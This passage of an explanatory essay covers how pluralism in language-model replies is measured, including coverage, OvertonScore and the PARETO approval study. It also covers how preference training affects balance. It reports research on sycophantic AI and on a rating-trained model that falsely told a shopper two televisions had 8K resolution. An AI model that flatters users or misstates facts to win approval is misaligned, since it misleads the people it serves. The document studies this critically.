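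The proposal also acknowledges that a model needs long replies to present several answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 study of models that are now old, found that alignment had moved models towards longer replies that each contained several of the original model's answers. But the pick and main alternative in the table covers both necklace perspectives in only 15 words. How much space a reply needs depends mostly on how many perspectives there are and how finely someone divides them. The definition also allows a reply to recommend one answer, provided that it presents the others too.

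### Coverage and validity

Coverage can increase for a bad reason, because a model that lists every position it can think of will probably include most of the reasonable ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore pairs coverage with validity. Let R be the reference set, the perspectives that people have identified as reasonable, and let S be the set of perspectives that the reply states. Then

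coverage = |S ∩ R| / |R|

validity = |S ∩ R| / |S|

The bars stand for the number of perspectives in a set, and S ∩ R contains the perspectives that appear in both sets. Coverage falls when the reply leaves out reasonable perspectives, and validity falls when it adds perspectives that aren't in the reference set.

Suppose the reference set for the tax question has four perspectives. Two support higher taxes on the wealthy, because the wealthy can best afford to pay or because great fortunes bring too much political power. Two oppose higher taxes, because they discourage investment or because people are entitled to what they earn. A reply gives five perspectives. Three match the reference set, and the other two are arguments that nobody makes, such as that wealthy people never use public services. The reply omits the argument about entitlement. Its coverage is 3/4 = 0.75 and its validity is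 3/5 = 0.6.

Now suppose one of the two invented arguments was instead a paraphrase, so that the reply repeats the point about ability to pay in different words. The reply then has only four distinct perspectives, and validity rises to 3/4 = 0.75. A judge that misses the paraphrase may count four matches against four reference perspectives and report a coverage of 1, although the reply still omits entitlement. Judges therefore have to merge paraphrases before counting.

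Both scores also depend on how complete the reference set is. If the set omits a defensible argument, a reply that includes that argument gets a lower validity score. A reply such as "It depends on the person" states no perspective, so its coverage is 0 and its validity is undefined, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

Neither coverage nor validity depends on whether the reply picks an answer. The reply that lists the necklace views and the reply that picks one and gives the main alternative both score 1 on both, so a developer who cares about directness has to measure it separately.

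### OvertonScore

A researcher could write the reference set, but might leave out views that are rare among researchers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* instead starts from answers that people wrote freely, splits them into separate claims that don't overlap, and checks how many of these claims a model's reply includes. It found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss this, so it would be better to ask the tax question both by itself and after "I think the rich should pay more."

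Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead asked people whether they felt represented by models' replies. They chose 60 questions on which opinions differ. Fifteen were political and 45 came from the PRISM dataset, including "Is piracy theft?" and "Do you believe in God?" They recruited 1,208 participants who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of the questions in a few sentences, then rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also marked whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral on at least ten other participants' answers.

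An algorithm grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. People approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those from outside it, so the groups reflect real differences of opinion, with some overlap. A reply covered a view if that group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The reply's coverage was the share of views it covered, and a model's OvertonScore was its average coverage over all the questions.

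Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the question of whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions. The algorithm found 49 people in favor of strict rules, 8 who opposed regulation, and 3 who wanted regulation balanced against its economic effects. A reply from OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the largest group, so its coverage was 1/3, or 0.33. A reply from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach" and covered only the group of three, so its coverage was also 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts people instead of groups, and gives o4-mini 49/60 = 0.82 and Llama 3/60 = 0.05.

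Llama's compromise is a perspective of its own, though it may sound more balanced. It left out the reasons of people who wanted strict rules and people who wanted none. An assistant that answered the necklace question with "a mix of gold and silver" would likewise leave out the reasons for choosing only one. To cover the disagreement, a reply has to state the views on either side of the compromise.

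All eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 on the full set of questions, after an adjustment for differences between questions. A reply that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17. Combining the eight replies, so that a view counted if any of them covered it, would have raised the score to 0.69. Only Google's Gemma 3 differed reliably from the average. The rankings also depended on the subject, with o4-mini coming first on the political questions but second to last on those from PRISM. Developers have since released much newer models, so these scores are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing an assistant.

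A reply can describe a view without making the people who hold it feel mostly represented, so the low scores don't mean that the replies mentioned only about 40% of the arguments. On a question about gun control, seven of the eight models were scored as covering none of the six views, though some of their replies may have described several. Similarly, someone who prefers gold might read "Silver, because it costs less. The main case for gold is that it doesn't tarnish" and give it a 3, because the reply states the case for gold but recommends silver. It would then cover both perspectives by the formula above but only one by OvertonScore. Stray and colleagues propose a measure based on whether people approve of a reply, which differs from both because readers may approve of a fair summary that gives their own view little space.

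The unweighted score can also depend on the ratings of a few people, because some groups are small. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so every question had about 60 respondents, whom the algorithm divided into as many as 19 groups. On a question about Russia as an ally, one reply covered four of the eight views, but only 7% of the respondents were in those four groups. The weighted score avoids this problem but may hide the omission of a serious minority view, so it makes sense to report both.

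### How well an LLM judge predicts people's ratings

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested, on the political questions only, whether an LLM judge could predict the ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of seven replies, and predicted the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70, so reading the text improved the predictions only slightly.

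The paper's headline result is better, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's ranking of models and the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But for each comparison, the researchers replaced the human ratings of only one of the eight models with the judge's scores, so most of the ranking stayed the same however well the judge did. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26.

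Much of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. The models' scores were also so close that small errors could change their order. A judge of this kind may still help a developer discard clearly weak versions of a model, which is the main use the paper proposes, and people could then rate the remaining versions. But it isn't accurate enough to decide between two models with similar scores.

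### Whether longer replies always score higher

One objection to all these scores is that a model can improve them by writing more. This is true of coverage in its simplest form. If a reply states three of four perspectives, another paragraph may add the fourth but can't remove the other three. Measuring validity only partly prevents this, because validity falls when the extra text adds unsupported views but not when it adds padding.

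The objection is weaker when the method does more than count mentions. Under Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's rules, adding a paragraph that rebuts an earlier argument can change that argument from asserted to dismissed, which lowers coverage. OvertonScore can fall too, since people who rated a one-sided reply 5 may rate a longer version 3 if it includes the case against their view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging to future work, so it isn't known how often this happens.

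Human judges may also be influenced by length. In *More Is Not More* (2026), people judged which of two replies contained the broader range of substantively different viewpoints. When they chose one, it was the longer reply 58.9% of the time, even though the two never differed by more than 30 words. This evidence is only suggestive, because the longer replies may really have been broader, and two judges of the same pair agreed only about half the time.

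The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan. They asked for replies of at most 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, and included one condition with no limit. Their reference set had 243 arguments for the 28 questions, nearly nine per question. Every model covered more of the arguments as the word limit rose, but none covered more than 58.4% even with a limit of 1,000 words. At that limit, the average reply ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

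Much of the extra length went into developing the same arguments further. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's shortest replies, an argument took up about 12% of 49 words, or roughly 6 words. In its longest, an argument took up about 4% of 881 words, or roughly 35. Longer replies cover more, but coverage grows much less than length.

Short replies also left out many of the same arguments each time. Depending on the model, 26% to 35% of the arguments never appeared in any reply written under a limit of 200 words or less. But each of these questions has only two basic answers, yes and no, and a reply that gave the best reason for each would cover both while stating only about two of nine arguments. How well a 50-word reply scores on coverage therefore depends on whether the reference set lists answers with their main reasons or every argument a debater might use.

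One way to take length into account is to divide by it:

coverage per 100 words = 100 × coverage / number of words

The table applies this to three of the short necklace replies and to a 356-word reply that states both perspectives.

| Reply | Words | Coverage | Coverage per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pick | 5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Pick and main alternative | 15 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| List of views | 19 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
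| Long reply with both perspectives | 356 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Padding no longer helps, and the long reply now scores far below the short ones that contain the same perspectives. But the bare pick scores highest because it is so short, even though it leaves out gold. Training a model to maximize this score would teach it to drop the alternative. Adding a length penalty to a coverage reward like the one in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) carries the same risk.

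It is safer to set a minimum coverage first and compare lengths only among the replies that reach it. If the minimum is 1, the bare pick is excluded and the 15-word reply wins. When a question has too many perspectives for a short reply to include them all, a developer can instead fix the length and compare coverage. Either way, the developer is judging how much a user should have to read.

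## What users prefer when they see the alternatives

Developers can require replies to state the main alternative, and experiments since 2025 suggest that users mind this less than one might fear when the question is political. People like a reply that agrees with them best, but they like a balanced one nearly as much, and much more than one that takes the other side. Someone who favors higher taxes on the wealthy may still be annoyed to get the case against those taxes as well, or may think that the assistant is dodging the question.

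### Approval of one-sided and balanced replies

The best evidence comes from PARETO, a dataset Stray and colleagues built from 208,152 ratings by 7,434 people in the United States. For each of 20 issues, they took ten questions from the discussion site Reddit and edited them lightly. Two were neutral, and the rest leaned mildly or strongly to one side. One leaning question about taxes was "Why are so many people against taxing the wealthy?"

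Each of the 200 prompts received eight replies. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) each wrote a default reply, instructed only to use about 150 words and light formatting. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side, stating the points as facts rather than as what "supporters say". It then shortened and combined these arguments into a balanced reply, with a brief opening, one paragraph for each side, and a closing sentence or two about the trade-offs. The two sides' paragraphs were equally long, and each side came first half the time.

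The balanced reply therefore contained much the same arguments as the one-sided replies without being longer, so readers who approved of it weren't just responding to its length.

Participants gave their own position on four issues and then read one reply about each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted the five possible answers to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaged them, so the scores are not percentages of people who approved. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and a reply would get 0.75 if every reader agreed with the statement, but not strongly.

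| Reply | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The researchers assigned readers to a side separately for each issue. A reader who opposed school vouchers was on the liberal side of that issue, even if they called themselves conservative and favored the death penalty. Many readers held such mixed views.

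Readers preferred the argument for their own side. Conservative readers gave the conservative argument their highest approval on 17 of the 20 issues, and liberal readers gave the liberal argument theirs on 14. But the balanced reply scored only 0.06 lower than the argument for the reader's own side, and at least 0.21 higher than the argument for the opposite side.

A developer who doesn't know what a user believes therefore does better with balance. If half the users are on each side, either one-sided argument averages about 0.61, and the balanced reply averages about 0.69. To do better with one-sided replies, an assistant would have to guess the user's side. Let q be the share of correct guesses. One-sided replies then win only if

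0.745q + 0.475(1 − q) > 0.685

where 0.745 and 0.475 are the average scores of one-sided replies among readers who share and oppose their position. This holds when q is greater than about 0.78. That might not be difficult for an assistant that remembers previous conversations, so approval alone gives a developer some reason to tell people what they already think. The threshold would also differ between issues, since it comes from averages over all 20.

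### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues used these scores to define political neutrality. They call a reply neutral if it has maximum equal approval, meaning that both sides approve of it about equally and that no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

The definition has two steps. The first removes every reply that some other reply beats. A reply is beaten if another one scores at least as high with both sides and strictly higher with one of them. The replies that remain form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The second step chooses the reply y on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores:

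minimize |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The averages in the table show why both steps are necessary. Without the first step, a reply that everybody disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral, and a refusal to discuss politics might well be such a reply. Grok's default reply has a gap of 0.01, the same as the balanced reply, but it is not on the frontier because the balanced reply scores higher with both sides. Five replies pass the first step: the two one-sided arguments, the balanced reply, and the defaults of Claude and GPT. The conservative argument passes because no other reply scores as high with conservatives, so the second step is needed to rule it out. The balanced reply has by far the smallest gap of the five.

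When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced reply was on the frontier for 17 issues and reached maximum equal approval for 12. On the other eight issues, a default reply from Claude, Gemini or GPT reached it. A model can therefore sometimes satisfy both sides without giving them equal paragraphs. On every issue, at least one of the eight replies scored above 0.60 with both sides.

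The argument for this definition starts from the purpose of neutrality. A mediator stays neutral so that both parties keep trusting them, and Stray and colleagues think society benefits from having some information sources that opponents both trust. Their data fit this purpose fairly well, because people who approved of a reply also tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again.

However, a side that is hard to please can strongly affect the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reply scores 0.70 and 0.50 with the two sides and another scores 0.52 and 0.51. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the second because its gap is smaller. The first side then loses 0.18 and the other gains 0.01. The researchers expect there to be many replies in between, in which case this wouldn't matter much, but a developer can test only a few.

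Both sides may also approve of a reply that is inaccurate. The researchers hope that readers will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards the truth, but they haven't tested this. In the dispute about vouchers, a false claim about test scores might survive if it sounded plausible to both sides. The definition doesn't measure coverage either, since both sides may be satisfied with a reply that gives one good reason for each and leaves out several others.

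### Where readers objected to balance

On average, readers approved of balanced replies only slightly less than arguments for their own side, but the gap was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservative readers' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for the conservative argument. On moving money from police departments to social services, liberal readers' approval was 14% lower for the balanced reply than for the liberal argument. Because the balanced replies gave both sides equal space, the researchers attribute these gaps to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all.

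One participant objected to a balanced reply on school vouchers, writing "There are not two sides of this coin". This complaint, usually called both-sidesism, is serious if the other side really has no case. But both sides of the voucher debate have defensible reasons, so the comment mainly shows how strongly the participant felt. If a developer dropped the other side whenever some readers objected like this, it would probably do so most often on the most bitterly disputed questions.

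Such complaints were also rare. Participants rated 4% of balanced replies very low, with an average of 0.25 or less across the seven statements, compared with 7% of default replies and 14% of one-sided ones. A language model sorted the participants' comments by the reasons they gave, and false balance came up in 10% of the comments on the balanced replies rated very low. So only about one in 250 readers of a balanced reply both rated it very low and complained of false balance. Twice as many complained that the reply was unclear or incoherent.

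More surprisingly, when users disliked a balanced reply, 45% of their comments called it one-sided or unbalanced. News researchers have often found that people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a pattern known as the hostile media effect. Developers therefore can't expect that giving each side equal space will convince everyone a reply is fair.

Readers who liked a balanced reply most often praised its respectful tone, clarity and balance. One participant wrote about the tax question, "It did not favor either viewpoint and it was short and to the point." But readers praised clarity and conciseness less often in the balanced replies they liked (72%) than in the one-sided ones (87%), although both had the same 150-word limit. Fitting two cases into that space probably makes each harder to follow.

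Some readers also valued directness. When people liked a one-sided reply, 26% of their comments praised the AI for taking a reasoned stance, compared with 9% when they liked a balanced one. A participant who liked Grok's default reply about gun control wrote that it "immediately stated it's answer". It's hard to tell from such comments how much people like a clear answer and how much they like one they agree with. Separating the two would require a reply that takes the reader's side but hedges, or one that clearly takes the opposite side.

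Ratings also depend on what participants are asked. When they rated whether a reply was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, the balanced reply scored at most 2% lower than the argument for their own side. Participants apparently found a one-sided reply about as fair as one that gave both sides equal space, provided that it was on their side. Asking users whether replies are fair is therefore a poor way to find out whether the replies leave out other views.

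### Limits of rating one reply at a time

PARETO asked participants to judge replies to other people's questions and to imagine that an AI had written them. The participants had no decision to make afterwards. A voter who has to fill in a ballot that evening might be more impatient with a reply that gives two sides, or more grateful for it. Participants gave lower ratings to replies when the prompt was charged, but the people who wrote the more heated Reddit posts might have reacted differently.

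Participants also saw only one reply per issue, so the averages don't show how many would have chosen a balanced reply over a one-sided one. Among conservative readers, the difference between 0.74 and 0.68 could mean that about a quarter would rate the balanced reply one step lower and the rest would rate both the same. It could also mean that many would prefer one reply and nearly as many would prefer the other. In a side-by-side comparison, even a slight preference can decide which reply wins. Preference training mostly uses such comparisons, so a reply with only a slightly lower average rating might still lose many of them.

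The study didn't include replies that pick an answer and then briefly give the main alternative, which would be the most useful kind here. Its balanced replies didn't pick an answer, and its one-sided replies left out the alternative and ran to two or three paragraphs. The results therefore don't show how people would react to "Yes, because the wealthy can best afford it" followed by a sentence on the other side.

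In a slightly earlier project, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did use side-by-side comparisons, though mainly to compare models. They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on replies from 24 models about 30 political topics. Participants judged the replies' partisan slant without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning Democratic. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced this impression, particularly among Republicans, and increased users' satisfaction.

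Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes two replies to a question about the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolishing it and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and users saw this reply as left-leaning. A Google model given the neutral instruction gave strong arguments from both sides and acknowledged that the issue was uncertain. Users generally found the neutral replies less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them.

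This supports the PARETO result with different participants, models and prompts. The neutral replies gave more than one side, but Harrison reports that they also used words such as "careful", "complex" and "balance" more often than the other replies did. Some of the improvement might therefore come from a cautious tone rather than the additional arguments. Hall points out that users may see a factually correct reply as slanted and a false one as neutral, so perceived slant is a better measure for questions of value than for claims that evidence can settle.

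### Why a dislike of uncertainty is a different matter

Some experiments seem to show that users want confident answers, but they mostly varied how sure an adviser sounded rather than how many views the adviser stated. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict with users' approval of balanced replies.

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments with 300 people in all, using replies from ChatGPT. The models are now old, but the result is mainly about people. Two of the experiments, with 151 participants, used questions about events too recent for the model to know. Participants saw one reply that admitted this and another that gave a confident but false answer. They chose the false reply 69% of the time, even though the instructions said that one of the two was false.

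The same participants rated accurate replies as more important than confident ones, and some commented that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more, so the result may not mean that users would rather be deceived than hear "I don't know". They also didn't need the information for anything, so they had nothing to lose by choosing a false reply. One of the two experiments added a small penalty, a 30-second wait if they wrongly answered a true-or-false question about the reply they had chosen, but this hardly changed their choices. In that experiment, the preference for falsehoods came almost entirely from participants with a bachelor's degree. The small number with more or less education mostly chose the honest reply, so the 69% figure may not apply to people in general.

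More importantly, participants were choosing between a false reply and an honest one that contained no answer. The honest reply had a coverage of zero, like "It depends on the person" or a refusal in the necklace example. A reply with two reasonable answers gives the user more information than a reply with one, so a preference against replies with no answer isn't evidence of a preference against replies with two.

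In a larger experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. About 290 of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on Microsoft Copilot's replies from 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

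| | No hedge | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people rely less on the AI and answer more questions correctly. When an answer began with one, people were more likely to search the internet themselves. But these hedges also made them less willing to use the system. The impersonal hedges had weaker and statistically insignificant effects on reliance and accuracy, and they didn't make people less willing to use the system. Users may therefore accept that a question is unclear more readily than an assistant that sounds unsure of itself.

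*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found a similar pattern in advice from people. It reported 11 studies in which 4,806 participants had to forecast uncertain events with the help of advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they more often picked an adviser whose advice was uncertain than one whose advice was certain.

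Advisers can be confident in themselves without being certain about the outcome. An adviser who says "There is a 70% chance of rain" admits that it might not rain, but is more precise and sounds more competent than one who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain". Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the same research, mentions one exception: people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

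Advice can also be more persuasive when it includes uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. These differences weren't always statistically significant, but they don't suggest that admitting uncertainty puts people off.

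None of these results measures how people react to answers that cover several options. The medical answers contained the same information with and without the hedge, and the advisers gave forecasts of single events. A reply that recommends silver and gives the main case for gold adds a second answer without expressing any doubt. Each question in these experiments also had one correct answer. The tax question has no single correct answer, so an assistant that gives both sides isn't admitting that it failed to find one.

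The research is still useful for deciding how to word a reply. An assistant that says "I'm not sure, but maybe silver" sounds incompetent and tells the buyer nothing about gold. One that says "Silver suits more people, but choose gold if she already wears it" sounds confident and tells the buyer when gold is the better choice. People who reject the first kind of reply may still accept the second.

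### Replies that agree and replies that give several views

Some recent experiments come closer to directly comparing one view with several, though they mostly compare an assistant that agrees with the user with one that doesn't take sides. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. The results are less favorable to balance than PARETO's, especially when people ask about their own lives.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled versions of an AI, in random order. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and one challenged the user's reasoning. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the AI that agreed,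 compared with the third expected by chance.

People who picked the agreeing AI were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people talked to either the agreeing or the impartial AI. The two groups gave their AIs similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives, but the agreeing one gave people more certainty and much more emotional support.

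This result doesn't settle how users feel about replies with several views, because the impartial AI's replies were probably colder as well as more balanced. The researchers made them by taking a model's normal replies and removing any validating language in a second step. The experiment didn't test a reply that says "That sounds like a miserable month, and I can see why you want to quit" and then gives the case for staying. Users might like such a reply as much as plain agreement.

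Tone may also explain the results of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which compared four personas. People who talked to an "objective" AI rated it 3.76 on average for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline AI. They also found it less respectful than the other three. An objective persona may contradict people bluntly without offering any other view, so the low ratings don't show what users think of coverage.

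Users often rate replies that agree with them only modestly higher. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, in both imagined and live conversations. In PARETO, approval fell by a similar amount from one-sided to balanced replies, although the two studies used different questions and scales.

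Giving both sides is also different from opposing the user. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot supported the person's views, opposed them, or gave arguments from both sides. People tended to trust the chatbot less when it consistently opposed them.

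The purpose of the conversation might account for much of the variation between studies. People preparing for a discussion need to know what the other side will say, so they may welcome arguments from both sides. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mainly want sympathy. The participants in PARETO had no personal problem to solve, which may be one reason they accepted balance so readily. A reply that works for the tax question may not satisfy someone who asks "Was I wrong to cancel on my sister?"

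### What happens after the first impression

All of these ratings measure how people feel soon after reading a reply. A reply can also affect what they decide, whether they regret that decision, and what they know about the views they reject. Replies that people rate higher sometimes lead to worse results on these outcomes.

In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. A developer who considered only people's willingness to use it would remove the hedges, and users would make more mistakes. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the opposing chatbot tended to lose people's trust, but those who had talked to it were the most likely to change their opinions in the later discussion with another person. Changing one's mind isn't always an improvement, because a chatbot that opposes everything a person says will sometimes argue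 against a correct opinion.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, in which 1,364 participants either talked to one of the three AIs about personal topics in 12 sessions over three weeks or used no AI. Throughout, people found the agreeing AI more helpful than the impartial one. By the end, however, users of the agreeing AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the impartial one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The two groups scored almost the same on intellectual humility, so there was no sign that several perspectives made people more open-minded. Presenting other views may do less for users than its supporters hope, at least over three weeks.

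Evidence about regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, Claude gave definitive verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship. These are direct answers to questions that usually have more than one reasonable answer. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

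In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users in the larger set sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These findings show that a rating at the end of a conversation can come too early to record regret, though they don't show that the users who gave a thumbs-up were the ones who later had regrets.

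*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers train on such early ratings. In the tests, small models that are now old advised shoppers played by a larger language model. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid for buying a suitable product. For example, a shopper who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

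When the researchers trained a model on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value to customers fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the model told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. When the simulated customers learned how the purchase turned out before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value both rose. Models trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

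The same remedy is harder to apply to contested questions. A person who buys the wrong television finds out when it arrives, but someone who reads only the case for higher taxes may vote on that basis and never learn that there was a good argument on the other side. Because that reader has nothing to regret, low regret is only weak evidence that a one-sided reply did no harm. The necklace is in between, because the buyer may notice that the silver necklace stays in its box but is unlikely to blame the assistant.

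A better test would measure what readers know. Researchers could show people a one-sided or a balanced reply to the tax question, wait a few days, and ask them to write the best argument for the side they reject. People on that side could then judge whether the argument matches their own. PARETO shows that most readers will accept a balanced reply, but it doesn't follow them after they finish reading, so it can't show whether they remember the arguments they approved of.

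## Does preference training penalize covering several views?

If most readers accept a balanced reply, training on people's ratings should produce assistants that give one. Some researchers have reached the opposite conclusion, that preference training teaches models to leave views out. The argument has four steps:

1. Raters choose decisive replies over replies that admit other answers.
2. Reward models learn this preference and ignore the raters who disagreed.
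3. Optimization turns a slight preference into a fixed habit.
4. Nothing else in training brings the lost views back.

If all four are true, and a small majority of raters prefer "Yes, raise taxes on the wealthy" to a reply that also gives the case against, nearly every user will read only the case for higher taxes. Each step has some support, but much of the evidence is about hedging or which of two replies a model writes more often, not how many views a single reply states.

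### Whether raters choose decisive replies

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They found that pretrained models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while preference-trained models did the reverse. To find out why, they searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones.

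Raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatically certain ones. But people seem to take plain statements as confident. In another of the team's experiments, people answering hard trivia questions relied on an AI's plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on its emphatic ones. When the AI expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models, shows a similar pattern. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and then checked how often people had chosen that reply. They combined the results into a measure called strength:

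strength = r × (2a − 1)

Here r is the share of pairs in which the two replies differ on the trait, and a is how often people chose the reply with more of it. If the replies differ in half of all pairs and people choose the one with more of the trait 60% of the time, the strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Confident statements also had a strength of 0.10, while an avoidant tone had −0.07 and admitting limitations or uncertainty had −0.05. Raters therefore lean slightly towards confidence, perhaps partly because confident replies are more often correct.

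None of this measures whether a reply covers several views. A reply can be entirely confident and still give both views, as in "Silver costs less, but gold doesn't tarnish." Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, came closer to testing whether people mind several views. They reanalyzed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings date from 2023, so the models are old. For each reply, they counted phrases that signal different viewpoints and phrases that signal caution, then estimated how each count was related to the rating, holding length and other features constant.

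Caution phrases made almost no difference to ratings (0.05 points higher for an increase of one standard deviation). Viewpoint phrases also made almost no difference (0.01 points) in the later turns of a conversation, where people compared two replies from the same model. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI went with ratings 2.14 points lower.

Counting phrases is a crude measure of coverage, because a reply can state two views without using any stock phrase. The result is also harder to interpret because people rated longer replies higher, especially in conversations about controversial topics, and thought those replies summarized more viewpoints. They may partly have been rewarding coverage, or the longer replies may only have seemed to cover more.

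Before the conversations, participants also rated how important it was for a model to summarize multiple viewpoints. The average rating was 76 out of 100, compared with about 90 for being helpful and relevant. This is weak evidence, because these stated priorities were weak predictors of which measurable features people rewarded.

These results fit what PARETO found with whole replies. Raters prefer decisive replies in the sense that they mark down refusals, evasion and expressions of doubt, but there is little evidence that they mark down a reply for stating several views.

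### What reward models learn from these choices

A reward model can greatly exaggerate a slight preference in its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on replies to questions about capital cities, worded with varying confidence. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies implies a 99.7% chance that raters will choose the plain one, but the human choices were far less one-sided.

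This result is striking, but it comes from one old reward model and from questions that each have one correct answer. If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is a worse reply than "It's Nouakchott". A low score for that hedged answer doesn't imply a low score for a reply that recommends silver and then gives the main case for gold.

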